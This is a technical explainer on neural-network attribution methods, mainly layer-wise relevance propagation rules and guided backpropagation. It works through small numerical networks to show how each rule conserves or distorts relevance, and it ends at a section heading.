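Biases are the most common reason that total relevance changes between the output and the input. In Samek and colleagues' version of LRP-0, the denominator zⱼ includes the bias, so the bias takes a share of the relevance that never reaches the input. This can reduce or increase the total. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a unit with a bias of 3. The sum is 6, and the inputs receive only half the relevance. With a bias of −2, the sum is 1 and the inputs receive three times the relevance. LRP-0 still equals gradient × input, because zⱼ is still the rectifier's input, but neither map then adds up to the output.

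Montavon and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator in their version of the rule, which makes the shares add up to 1 again but can reverse their signs. If a unit has contributions of 1 and −2 and a bias of 3, they sum to 2 and the unit is active, but the contributions alone sum to −1. Dividing by −1 gives shares of −1 and 2, so the input that lowered the unit's activation receives positive relevance.

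The ε rule deliberately discards some relevance. Without biases, a unit passes on the fraction zⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) of its relevance, so weakly active units lose the largest fraction. In the table above, an ε of 0.1 removed a third of the total because h₁ and the output both have sums of only 1. The total can also change sign, since units with positive and negative relevance can lose different fractions. With ε = 1, the same network gives 1.25 and −1.375, which add up to −0.125, although the output is 1.

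The αβ rule does not conserve relevance at a unit that has no negative contributions. The positive inputs receive α times the unit's relevance, but no input receives the balancing −β. This happens at h₂ in the small network, where both inputs contribute positively. Its relevance is −1, so with α = 2 it passes on −2, which brings the total at the input to 0. A negative bias counts as a negative contribution and would balance the sum, but that share would stay with the bias instead of reaching the inputs. The z+ rule avoids this problem because its β is zero.

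Other standard layers are easier to handle. In max-pooling, the input with the largest value receives all the relevance. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so any of the rules applies. After training, batch normalisation rescales activations by fixed amounts, and Samek and colleagues merge it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP. The merged layer has a bias, which can absorb relevance, as any bias can.

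### Residual connections

Many image networks since 2015 have residual connections, which carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the block's output. LRP's original rules describe how relevance passes between consecutive layers, so an implementation needs a way to divide relevance between the two paths. Copying all of it to both, as ordinary backpropagation does with the gradient at an addition, would double the total relevance at every block. ResNet50, a standard classifier, has 16 blocks, so the total could grow by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

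In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) divide the relevance at each addition in proportion to the absolute values on the two paths. If the direct path carries s and the block's layers produce m, the direct path receives |s| / (|s| + |m|) of the relevance and the layers receive the rest. They apply the z+ rule elsewhere in the network.

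They checked the total relevance on 100 ImageNet images at the network's input, the input of the first block and the input of the last block. All three totals matched the model's predicted probability for the class, so the amount being divided was the probability, not the logit. The match confirms that the implementation neither creates nor loses relevance. It isn't evidence that the map is faithful, because an equal split at every addition would pass the same check.

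The absolute values also have a drawback. If the direct path carries 3 and the layers produce −2, the sum is 1. LRP-0 would treat the addition as a weighted sum and assign shares of 3 and −2. Otsuki and colleagues' rule assigns 0.6 and 0.4, so the layers get positive credit for an activation that they reduced. Bach and colleagues had rejected absolute-value shares for this reason.

Otsuki and colleagues compared several ways of splitting relevance, all of which conserve its total. They tested each by adding an image's highest-scored pixels to a blank picture and, separately, deleting them from the original. Their score is the average class probability during insertion minus the average during deletion, so higher is better. The proportional split scored 0.545 and an equal split 0.517. Sending no relevance along direct paths that leave the signal unchanged gave 0.510 with either split.

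A final step, rounding the relevance scores to eight levels, had a larger effect, raising the result from 0.376 to 0.510 in a separate comparison. Otsuki and colleagues added it because the raw maps concentrated too much relevance in irrelevant regions. Rounding changes the sum of the scores, so the finished map no longer has the conservation property named in the method's title.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

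The early LRP rules were heuristics. Montavon and colleagues set out to derive them from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slope there. If the chosen point x̃ is a root, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the expansion reads

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term is a natural candidate for the relevance of one feature. Ideally, x̃ would be the same photograph with only the object removed.

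Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and can fail. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, where the network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting one, the expansion around the nearest root also lost a large fraction of the output. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply a separate expansion at each unit. They assume that a unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, Rⱼ = cⱼhⱼ, and look for a point where the activation falls to zero. Starting from the actual inputs h, they move along some direction v until the unit's sum reaches zero. The distance to that point cancels out of the result and leaves the shares

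sⱼᵢ = Wⱼᵢvᵢ / Σₖ Wⱼₖvₖ

The choice of direction determines the rule. For the unit max(0, x₁ − x₂) with inputs 2 and 1, the possibilities include:

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| z+ rule | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded-pixel rule, range 0 to 4 | (2, −3) | (1.6, 1.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
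| w² rule | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every root lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where the unit switches off. Samek and colleagues explain each rule's behaviour by its root's distance from the input. The root for LRP-0 is the origin, which is far from the input, so comparing the two brings in irrelevant differences. The γ rule has a closer root, which they consider a better reference.

The argument for using the z+ rule in hidden layers is that rectifier outputs are never negative, so a root should have no negative entries either. The z+ direction guarantees this if no bias is positive. (Real networks do have positive biases, and Montavon and colleagues treat them as extra inputs that can absorb relevance.) But the LRP-0 direction also avoids negative entries. The z+ rule differs from LRP-0 in meeting a further requirement, that no relevance be negative, which Montavon and colleagues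 describe as assuming a model without contradictory evidence. The derivation therefore can't justify the z+ rule's disregard of negative evidence, because it assumes there is none.

### The objections to the derivation

A rectifier network is piecewise linear, so its inputs fall into regions where the gradient is constant. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where the root may lie, and the rules don't ensure that the root stays inside it.

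One study tested whether roots lie in the same linear region as the input by comparing the gradients at both points for 1,000 inputs to a small, random three-layer network. LRP-0 and the γ, w² and z+ rules all produced some roots where the gradient differed, so those roots lay in another region. Some roots also gave exactly the same network output as the original input, and comparing the input with such a point can't explain the output. One untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the rules fail in trained classifiers.

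Sixt and Landgraf's main theorems concern what happens when the expansion at one layer builds on the expansion above it. In one dimension, the relevance after a single step is W(h − h̃), where h̃ is the root, and the next step differentiates this expression. If the root doesn't move when the input changes slightly, the derivative is W, the ordinary gradient, and the procedure reduces to gradient × (input − root). With a root at zero, this is gradient × input again. If the root moves with the input, the derivative becomes W(1 − dh̃/dh). The theory puts almost no limits on how the root moves, so a suitable choice of dh̃/dh can produce any map. They conclude that the theory therefore doesn't support any particular explanation.

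The published z+ rule avoids the unwanted term by treating cⱼ as constant. Samek and colleagues, in a chapter that predates the criticism, defend this by arguing that cⱼ depends on the activations only through nested sums, which dilute the effect of any one activation. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't limit the error. The proof for LRP-0 shows that the assumption is exact for that rule, because cⱼ is the gradient, which doesn't change within a region. The assumption fits the z+ rule less well, because cⱼ then also depends on the ratio of a unit's activation to its positive contributions, and that ratio varies with the input.

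This removes a theoretical reason for trusting z+ maps, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Tests and direct analysis of the rule must settle whether they are faithful. The rule also has a separate problem in deep networks, where its maps can become nearly independent of the upper layers.

### Products and attention

The rules so far apply to sums with fixed weights. Some networks also multiply activations by each other, and there is no obvious way to divide relevance between the factors of a product. LSTM networks, which process sequences, multiply a signal by a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it passes. Samek and colleagues describe three rules for this: give all the relevance to the signal, divide it equally, or divide it in proportion to the two values. All three conserve the total, so conservation again doesn't determine which rule to use. In the comparisons they report on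 standard LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal clearly worked best.

Transformers have the same difficulty in their attention layers. The output for each token is a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, and the network computes the weights from the input. For a product a·v, gradient × input gives a·v to each factor, or twice the output in total. AttnLRP, a set of rules from 2024, corrects this double counting. As Lee and Millan Arias restate the rule, it divides by twice the output, so the attention weights and the vectors each receive half the relevance, and the total is unchanged apart from a small ε.

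The attention weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. AttnLRP's rule for this step gives raw score xᵢ the relevance

xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where sᵢ is the softmax output and Rᵢ its relevance. This doesn't conserve the total in general. With two raw scores of 1, both outputs are 0.5. If their relevances are 1 and 0, the raw scores receive 0.5 and −0.5, and the total falls from 1 to 0. One can avoid the loss by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance to the vectors. The layer is then an ordinary weighted sum, but the map no longer explains why the model attended to those tokens.

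Transformers also have residual connections, which were ignored in an earlier adaptation of LRP by Ali and colleagues (2022), according to Otsuki and colleagues. Lee and Millan Arias's system, DynamicLRP, handles them with a rule for each elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix product, instead of for each type of layer. At an addition, it uses the same absolute-value split as Otsuki and colleagues. The split requires the two added values, which the software doesn't store because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the split until it can recompute the values from activations stored elsewhere in the network.

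The system had rules for 47 kinds of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it. Depending on the rules, even a fully covered network can lose relevance at every bias and every softmax, so that the relevance no longer adds up to the output.

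## What the maps add up to and which evidence they drop

LRP divides a fixed amount, the output score, among the inputs, so any gap between its scores and the output has an identifiable source, such as a bias or a softmax. Guided backpropagation doesn't divide up the output, and the unweighted sum of its scores has no particular meaning. To compare the two methods, one can multiply the backward signal at each unit by that unit's activation, as gradient × input does with the pixels, and track the total layer by layer back to the input.

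### Why the guided total grows

In a rectifier network without biases, the true gradient keeps this total constant. Putting the chain rule into the sum for one layer gives

Σᵢ hᵢrᵢ = Σᵢ hᵢ Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ [zⱼ > 0] rⱼ = Σⱼ [zⱼ > 0] rⱼ Σᵢ Wⱼᵢhᵢ = Σⱼ [zⱼ > 0] rⱼzⱼ = Σⱼ hⱼrⱼ

The inner sum Σᵢ Wⱼᵢhᵢ is zⱼ, and [zⱼ > 0] zⱼ is hⱼ, so the total stays f from the top to the input. Gradient × input therefore adds up to the output for bias-free rectifier networks as well as for linear models, the only case Sarpong and Commey list. If every input shrinks toward zero by the same factor, every sum shrinks by that factor too, so the same units stay on and the network is linear along that line.

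Now let gⱼ be the guided signal that arrives at unit j from above. The only change to the chain rule is that [gⱼ]⁺ replaces rⱼ. The same steps give

Σᵢ hᵢgᵢ = Σⱼ hⱼ[gⱼ]⁺ = Σⱼ hⱼgⱼ + Σⱼ hⱼ[−gⱼ]⁺

The last sum is the size of the negative part that the backward mask deleted. It can't be negative, because activations can't. Each layer of rectifiers therefore leaves the total unchanged or raises it by exactly what it deleted, and at the input

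Σᵢ xᵢgᵢ = f + everything deleted on the way down

The total can't fall below f. It also can't be negative, because at the lowest rectifier layer it equals Σⱼ hⱼ[gⱼ]⁺, so even a class with a logit of −5 gets scores that add up to zero or more.

A small network shows the growth:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- f = h₁ − h₂

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the hidden units are 5 and 1, and f = 4. The signals at the hidden units are 1 and −1. Guided backpropagation deletes the −1, which removes the second unit's contribution of −1·1 and raises the total from 4 to 5.

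More layers compound the effect. Suppose we add two units, k₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₂) and k₂ = max(0, h₁ + h₂), on top of the first two, and the output is 2k₁ − k₂. Their activations are 4 and 6, so the output is 2.

| Layer | Gradient signals | Gradient total | Guided signals on arrival | Guided total | Deleted at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁, k₂ | 2, −1 | 2 | 2, −1 | 2 | 6 |
| h₁, h₂ | 1, −3 | 2 | 2, −2 | 8 | 2 |
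| x₁, x₂ | −2, 4 | 2 | 2, 2 | 10 | none |

After two layers of rectifiers, the guided total is five times the output. The two methods also disagree about the sign of x₁.

The inequality can fail when the network has biases. In that case Σᵢ Wⱼᵢhᵢ equals zⱼ − bⱼ instead of zⱼ, so every active unit with a positive signal subtracts bⱼ[gⱼ]⁺ from the total, and large positive biases can pull the total below f. With DeconvNet, the inequality can also fail without biases, because DeconvNet passes positive signals through inactive units, whose negative sums lower the total.

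### One network under every rule

In the network with a single hidden layer, LRP-0 assigns relevances of 5 to h₁ and −1 to h₂. h₁ passes 3 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, while h₂ passes −3 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, so the map is 0 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The z+ rule assigns no relevance to h₂, because its contribution to the output is negative, and all 4 to h₁. This is divided between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 3 to 2, so the map is 2.4 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂.

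| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input and LRP-0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 12 |
| z+ rule | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation × input | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The αβ rule triples the total because h₁ has no negative contributions. Using a factor of 1 instead of α at units with only positive contributions would correct the total. The map would then be −3.2 and 7.2, which adds up to 4 but reverses the sign of x₁'s attribution, so the handling of a special case can change whether a feature counts for or against the output.

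We can test these maps by setting the inputs to zero one at a time and recomputing the output. Without x₁ the output falls from 4 to 2, and without x₂ it falls from 4 to 0. By this measure x₂ matters twice as much as x₁, but the z+ rule and guided backpropagation × input both rank x₁ first. Plain guided backpropagation scores them equally.

The reason is that, for inputs that aren't negative, the network computes

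f = x₂ + min(x₁, x₂)

Increasing x₁ raises the output only until x₁ equals x₂. Here x₁ already exceeds x₂, so a small change in x₁ has no effect, although removing x₁ lowers the output by 2. Increasing x₂ raises the output both by raising h₁ and by lowering h₂, which reduces the output. The z+ rule and guided backpropagation both drop h₂, so their maps omit the second effect.

LRP-0 gets the order right but gives x₁ nothing, even though removing x₁ halves the output. Whether this is an error depends on how one divides credit for a minimum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the example min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method, integrated gradients, gives all the credit to the smaller input. It multiplies each input's distance from a baseline by the average gradient on the straight line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley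 value, which averages the effect of adding a feature over every possible order, gives each input half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

For f in the small network, integrated gradients assigns 0 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, as LRP-0 does, and the Shapley value assigns 1 and 3. All three methods rank x₂ first, as does removal. The z+ rule reverses this ranking even though it conserves the total exactly, so conservation doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

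### Maps for different outputs

This table uses other outputs built on the same two hidden units to show how much each method depends on the output it explains. Each cell lists the value for x₁, then x₂, and a negative fall means a rise.

| Output | Value | LRP-0 | z+ rule | Guided × input | Fall when the input is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | 4 | 0, 4 | 2.4, 1.6 | 3, 2 | 2, 4 |
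| 2h₁ − 3h₂ | 7 | −3, 10 | 4.2, 2.8 | 6, 4 | 3, 10 |
| h₁ − 6h₂ | −1 | −15, 14 | −0.6, −0.4 | 3, 2 | −3, 14 |

The three outputs use the second hidden unit to very different degrees. The z+ rule and guided backpropagation still divide their scores in the ratio 3 to 2 every time. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so the first two outputs would produce the same picture. The weight on h₂ has no influence on the direction of either map as long as it stays negative. (If the weights on h₁ and h₂ swapped signs, both maps would change direction.)

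LRP-0 does respond to the weight on h₂, but its scores do not measure the effect of removing an input. For 2h₁ − 3h₂, it gives x₁ a score of −3, while removing x₁ lowers the output by 3. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A small increase in x₁ from its present value lowers the output, even though the output is higher with x₁ at that value than without it. The score of −3 therefore does not mean that the network would be more confident without x₁.

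The z+ rule does worst in the last row, where h₁ provides the only support for the output but receives a relevance of −1. This happens because a rule with no negative shares gives every unit the sign of the output. Bach and colleagues had rejected the absolute-value rule for the same fault. The z+ rule avoids this fault only when the output is positive and the model contains no evidence against that output.

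### How little a fixed total guarantees

Many rules conserve relevance, so Bach and colleagues suggest a further constraint to narrow the choice. If a unit's sum and relevance are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution to that unit should not receive a smaller share of its relevance. The z+ rule satisfies this constraint at every unit of the small network but still ranks the inputs wrongly, because the constraint applies to each unit separately. It doesn't cover cases where a feature acts through several units and the rule has dropped one of them.

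We can learn even less about single features from a fixed total alone. Sarpong and Commey point out that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature, and their outputs differ too, a complete map must give that feature a nonzero score. When several features differ, completeness implies only that at least one of them has a nonzero score.

*Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022) describes two problems under the heading "Paradox of Conservation". The first is that rules such as LRP-0 and the αβ rule normalise contributions at each unit, so the starting logit sets the total relevance but does not affect how it is distributed. A larger starting logit scales every score by the same factor, and a negative starting value only reverses the signs.

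Their second problem concerns the αβ rule. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, they sent the relevance for "dog" separately through the positive and the negative weights. The two resulting maps highlighted nearly the same parts of the picture, because strongly active neurons received most of the relevance in both. Subtracting one map from the other preserves the total relevance but leaves only the difference between two similar maps.

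A fixed signed total also allows very large scores. With α = 2 and β = 1, a unit with a relevance of 1 can pass on 2 to some inputs and −1 to others, so the sum of absolute values can triple at every layer while the signed total stays the same. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive upper limits on the positive and negative scores for an output scaled to 1. After t layers, the positive scores add up to at most 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ, and the absolute values of the negative scores add up to at most 2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹. For ten layers and β = 1, these limits are 524,288 and 262,144. Real maps may stay far below them, but conservation doesn't prevent large scores that cancel. Under the z+ rule, where β = 0, no scores cancel and their sum can't exceed 1.

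### What each filter removes

The table compares where each method filters by sign.

| Method | Quantity whose sign matters | What happens to negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input and LRP-0 | None | They stay |
| Guided backpropagation | The signal arriving at a rectifier | It deletes them |
| RectGrad | Activation times arriving signal | It deletes them, along with positive values below a threshold |
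| z+ rule | Each contribution to a unit's sum | It deletes them |
| γ rule | Each contribution to a unit's sum | They count for less relative to positive ones |
| αβ rule, β > 0 | Each contribution to a unit's sum | They stay, with their own fixed weight β |

Guided backpropagation adds the signals a rectifier receives from the units above before filtering them. Suppose an active rectifier receives 5 from one unit and −3 from another. The sum of 2 passes, reduced from 5 by the negative signal. If the two values are 3 and −5, the sum is −2, and guided backpropagation deletes the positive signal along with the negative one. The z+ rule filters before adding, so in both cases it drops the negative connection and keeps the positive one.

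The rules also differ at the lowest layer, where the z+ rule drops negative weights and guided backpropagation keeps them. A guided map can therefore contain negative scores that represent evidence against a low-level pattern, such as a bright pixel where an edge detector needs a dark one. But it contains nothing from a unit whose backward signal is negative.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) class guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule as "negative filtering rules", which delete terms from the ordinary backward pass and thereby raise the sum of activation times signal. For guided backpropagation, this is the inequality derived above. The z+ rule also raises the sum by deleting negative weights, but then scales the result down to conserve the total. In the small network, deleting the negative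 weights gives 3 and 2 after multiplication by the input, and scaling these by 4/5 gives the z+ map, 2.4 and 1.6. The z+ map here differs from the guided map only in this scaling, which restores the total but not the contributions of the deleted weights.

Zheng and colleagues then ignore the scaling because software normalises maps before displaying them. This is safe only if every unit needs the same factor. For the output h₁ + h₂, the z+ rule gives 4 and 2, whereas deleting the negative weights and scaling the whole map once gives 4.5 and 1.5. The units need different factors because the scaling has to compensate for negative contributions, which only h₂ has.

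A classifier needs negative evidence. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) conclude that negative relevance is also crucial to attribution maps, because maps built only from positive shares lose information about the upper layers as depth grows.

### Positive evidence that travels through two negative steps

Deleting negative signals can also remove evidence for an output. If a feature suppresses a unit that would have lowered the output, the feature raises the output, because the two negative signs multiply to a positive one. A filter that deletes the signal at the first negative sign omits this positive contribution.

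Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a network of this kind. It has two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and can be written as

- h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)
- y = 1 − h

With both inputs at 0.3, h is 0.4 and y is 0.6. Raising either input raises y one for one, and gradient × input gives each a score of 0.3. The guided signal at h is −1, so guided backpropagation gives both inputs zero despite their effect on y. The z+ rule also gives them zero, because h contributes negatively to y and the bias receives all the relevance. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives each input 0.3, because it passes negative relevance to h and then reverses the sign again in the next step.

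If both inputs are 1, the unit h is off and y has stopped rising at 1. The true gradient is then zero as well, so LRP-0 shares this failure. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT for such cases. It compares every unit's activation with its value on a reference input. Relative to a reference of zero, h has fallen by 1 and y has risen by 1, and DeepLIFT credits each input with 0.5. It can also track positive and negative contributions separately instead of deleting one kind. Shrikumar and colleagues add that Guided Grad-CAM has the same fault as guided backpropagation. It multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by a coarse map, which can't restore a score that is already zero.

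Sundararajan and colleagues use a different network to show that guided backpropagation can ignore a feature for every possible input:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

When x₁ = 3, the output falls steadily from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. The signal passed back to the rectifier around x₂ is never positive because its weight is −1, so guided backpropagation always gives x₂ a score of zero. This violates an axiom called sensitivity, which requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero score.

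DeconvNet violates the axiom too, though the main text of their paper gives the wrong reason. It says both methods block the signal at rectifiers that are off, but DeconvNet doesn't apply the forward mask. The example in the appendix is correct for both methods because it relies on the backward mask alone.

The rectifier around x₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is positive, yet it determines whether guided backpropagation's map records the negative evidence from x₂. Without the rectifier, guided backpropagation would give x₂ a score of −1 whenever the output is positive. The z+ rule gives x₂ zero with or without the rectifier, because it drops the negative contribution directly. The z+ rule doesn't solve the sensitivity problem, although Sundararajan and colleagues treat LRP as a method that does.

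### When equal functions get different maps

Their main objection to LRP is that it violates implementation invariance. Two networks that produce the same output for every input should receive the same map. Otherwise the map may depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights the training happened to reach. Their example compares the network above with a second one that applies the constant earlier:

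max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. The scores depend on how LRP-0 treats the bias:

| Treatment of the bias | First network | Second network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| It takes its share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |

The objection holds only for the first version. The second equals gradient × input, so it gives equivalent networks the same map, because their gradients are equal. But it doesn't conserve the total at the input, since −1 stays at the bias. For this pair of networks, neither version of LRP-0 both conserves the total and gives a map that is independent of the implementation.

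The z+ rule can fail even without biases. Consider

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂)

If neither input is negative, the output is x₁. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 3, and LRP-0 assigns 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The z+ rule drops the second term and divides the 3 in proportion to each input's contribution to the first term, giving 1.8 and 1.2. Guided backpropagation gives 1 and 1. The z+ rule and guided backpropagation therefore both credit x₂, which has no effect on the output when neither input is negative. For a network that computed max(0, x₁) directly, the z+ rule would give 3 and 0, and guided backpropagation would give 1 and 0.

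In their survey, Sarpong and Commey mark LRP as implementation-invariant under its "standard rules". The example shows that this claim can't hold for the z+ rule. They do warn that some LRP rules can give relevance to a feature that the output doesn't depend on.

These two networks compute the same function in different ways. Their maps can reasonably differ if they are meant to describe internal computation, but have no reason to differ if they are supposed to show which pixels the output depends on.

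A related test is linearity. As *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) defines it, the map for a weighted sum of two outputs must equal the same weighted sum of their maps. In the earlier network, twice the output h₁ − h₂ minus the output 2h₁ − 3h₂ leaves h₂:

| Method | Map for h₂ | Same combination of the two maps |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| z+ rule | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
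| Guided backpropagation | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The z+ rule therefore loses linearity just as guided backpropagation does, even though the two outputs differ only in a purely linear last layer.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost-sharing that connects these objections. Only methods that integrate gradients along a path from a baseline to the input always satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance while giving zero to features with no effect. Integrated gradients is one such method, and it uses a straight path. In a bias-free rectifier network with a baseline of zero, it gives the same map as LRP-0 because the gradient doesn't change along that path. The theorem implies that an LRP rule outside this group that satisfies completeness must violate at least one of the other properties.

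### The argument that filtering removes noise

The main defence of these filters is practical: they are meant to reduce the noise in deep networks' gradients, which LRP-0 inherits. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) interprets an LRP rule that favours positive contributions as a smoother chain rule with a bias toward positive values, and notes that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation use the same idea. Binder and colleagues also present modified gradients as a response to noise. They say that LRP has repeatedly scored well on tests of faithfulness, though the reasons are still poorly understood.

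*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) goes further and says that LRP avoids shattered gradients and sudden jumps because it doesn't rely on gradients. This can't be true of LRP-0, which equals gradient × input in rectifier networks. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the jumps with a single unit, max(0, x − 10). Just below x = 10, gradient × input gives x a score of zero. Just above it, x scores slightly more than 10 and the bias scores −10, although the output has barely changed. Under the z+ rule, the score of x equals the output, so it rises smoothly from zero.

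Binder and colleagues' limits also support the claim that the z+ rule is stable. Their analysis averages maps over m randomly altered copies of an image, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The number of copies needed to guarantee a given precision grows with the square of the range the scores can span. For an output scaled to 1, that range is at most 1 under the z+ rule, whatever the network's weights. For α = 2 and β = 1, their limit is already 12 in a two-layer network, so the guarantee requires 144 times as many copies. These are worst-case figures, but they show that deleting negative contributions makes the maps more stable.

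A stable map is useful only if the terms left in it are evidence. The small networks above have no noise, and the deleted terms contribute to the output. The filters depend only on sign, so they treat these terms the same way they would treat noise.

Noise includes positive signals too. Suppose a pixel receives 100 signals, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum usually lies between −20 and 20, so a map of such pixels looks like static. Deleting the negative signals leaves a sum that usually lies between 40 and 60. The pixels now have similar positive scores, so the map looks smooth, but half the random variation remains. The rest of each score is a constant of about 50, which carries no information about the output.

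SmoothGrad reduces noise in gradient maps by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their maps. Averaging signed gradients keeps negative evidence and lets random signals cancel, but it requires many backward passes instead of one. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so we still know what it measures. The identity fails if one takes absolute values before averaging, as the common version does. In a real network, the constant that sign filtering leaves behind differs between pixels. It can vary with the image's brightness, and the filtered map can then look like the input.

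## Why guided backpropagation redraws the input image

In a network with random weights, the guided map is approximately a copy of the input image. Nie and colleagues proved this for a simple convolutional network and showed that the choice of class barely changes the map. A random network has learned nothing about cats or dogs, so a sharp picture of a cat in its guided map can't be evidence for any class. For trained networks, they argue less rigorously that guided backpropagation performs "partial image recovery", redrawing the parts of the image that pass through the convolutional layers.

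### The theorem and its proof

The network in the theorem has one convolutional layer with N filters, a layer of rectifiers and a dense layer, in which every output depends on every unit below. It has no biases. Each filter covers one small patch of the image at a time. Let yⱼ be the p pixel values in patch j, wᵢ the p weights of filter i, and Vᵢⱼ the weight from filter i at patch j to the explained logit. The logit is

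f = Σⱼ Σᵢ Vᵢⱼ max(0, wᵢ·yⱼ)

where wᵢ·yⱼ is the sum of the patch's pixel values weighted by the filter. Nie and colleagues draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

The backward signal at filter i and patch j is simply Vᵢⱼ, so guided backpropagation gives the patch the scores

gⱼ = Σᵢ [Vᵢⱼ]⁺ · [wᵢ·yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ

and adds the scores wherever patches overlap. With many filters, the sum is close to N times its average term. The upper weight Vᵢⱼ is independent of the filter wᵢ, so the average of their product is the product of two averages.

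The backward mask sets negative upper weights to zero, so the average upper weight is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. Without the mask, positive and negative weights would cancel. Each class has its own random upper weights, but the masked average is the same for all classes.

The average filter depends on the forward mask. Split each filter into a part along the direction of the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch affects whether the unit is on, and the unit is on only if that part is positive. The mask therefore leaves an average of 0.4c in the direction of the patch. The parts at right angles point one way as often as the opposite way, so they cancel. The average term is

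(c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ = (c²/2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

where ‖yⱼ‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. The scores for each patch are thus a rescaled copy of the patch, and together the copies form the image.

The gradient and DeconvNet each lack one of guided backpropagation's two masks. The upper weights average to zero in the gradient, while the filters average to zero in DeconvNet because it also includes filters that point away from the patch. Only random fluctuations remain in both cases, and a second theorem describes the two maps as Gaussian noise.

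According to the theorem, the guided map is approximately the input x. But the proof recovers each patch divided by its length, which yields x only if all patches have about the same length. Otherwise, a patch of small pixel values appears as strongly in the map as a patch of large ones. The forward mask discards the length because it records only whether each weighted sum is positive, and doubling the patch doesn't change that. *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016) describes the same limit in signal processing, where a signal's direction, but not its magnitude, can be recovered from the signs of such sums.

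### An example with eight directions

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with eight weight vectors in the plane. For a numerical example, let the patch be (1, 0) and the weight vectors be eight evenly spaced unit vectors, at 22.5, 67.5, 112.5 and 157.5 degrees to either side of it. Each direction has two filters, one with an upper weight of 1 and one with an upper weight of −1, so the upper weights average zero. The filters in the four directions nearest the patch are active.

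| Method | Filters that contribute | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Both filters in each of the four nearest directions | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | The filter with upper weight 1 in all eight directions | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | The filter with upper weight 1 in the four nearest directions | (2.61, 0) |

Another class might have the two upper weights in each direction swapped. The guided map would still be (2.61, 0), because each direction would still have one filter with a positive upper weight.

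Turning the patch by less than 22.5 degrees doesn't change the map either, because the same filters stay on. The map's direction then differs slightly from the patch's. With more filters, the gaps between their directions shrink, and so does this error.

### Why small filters matter

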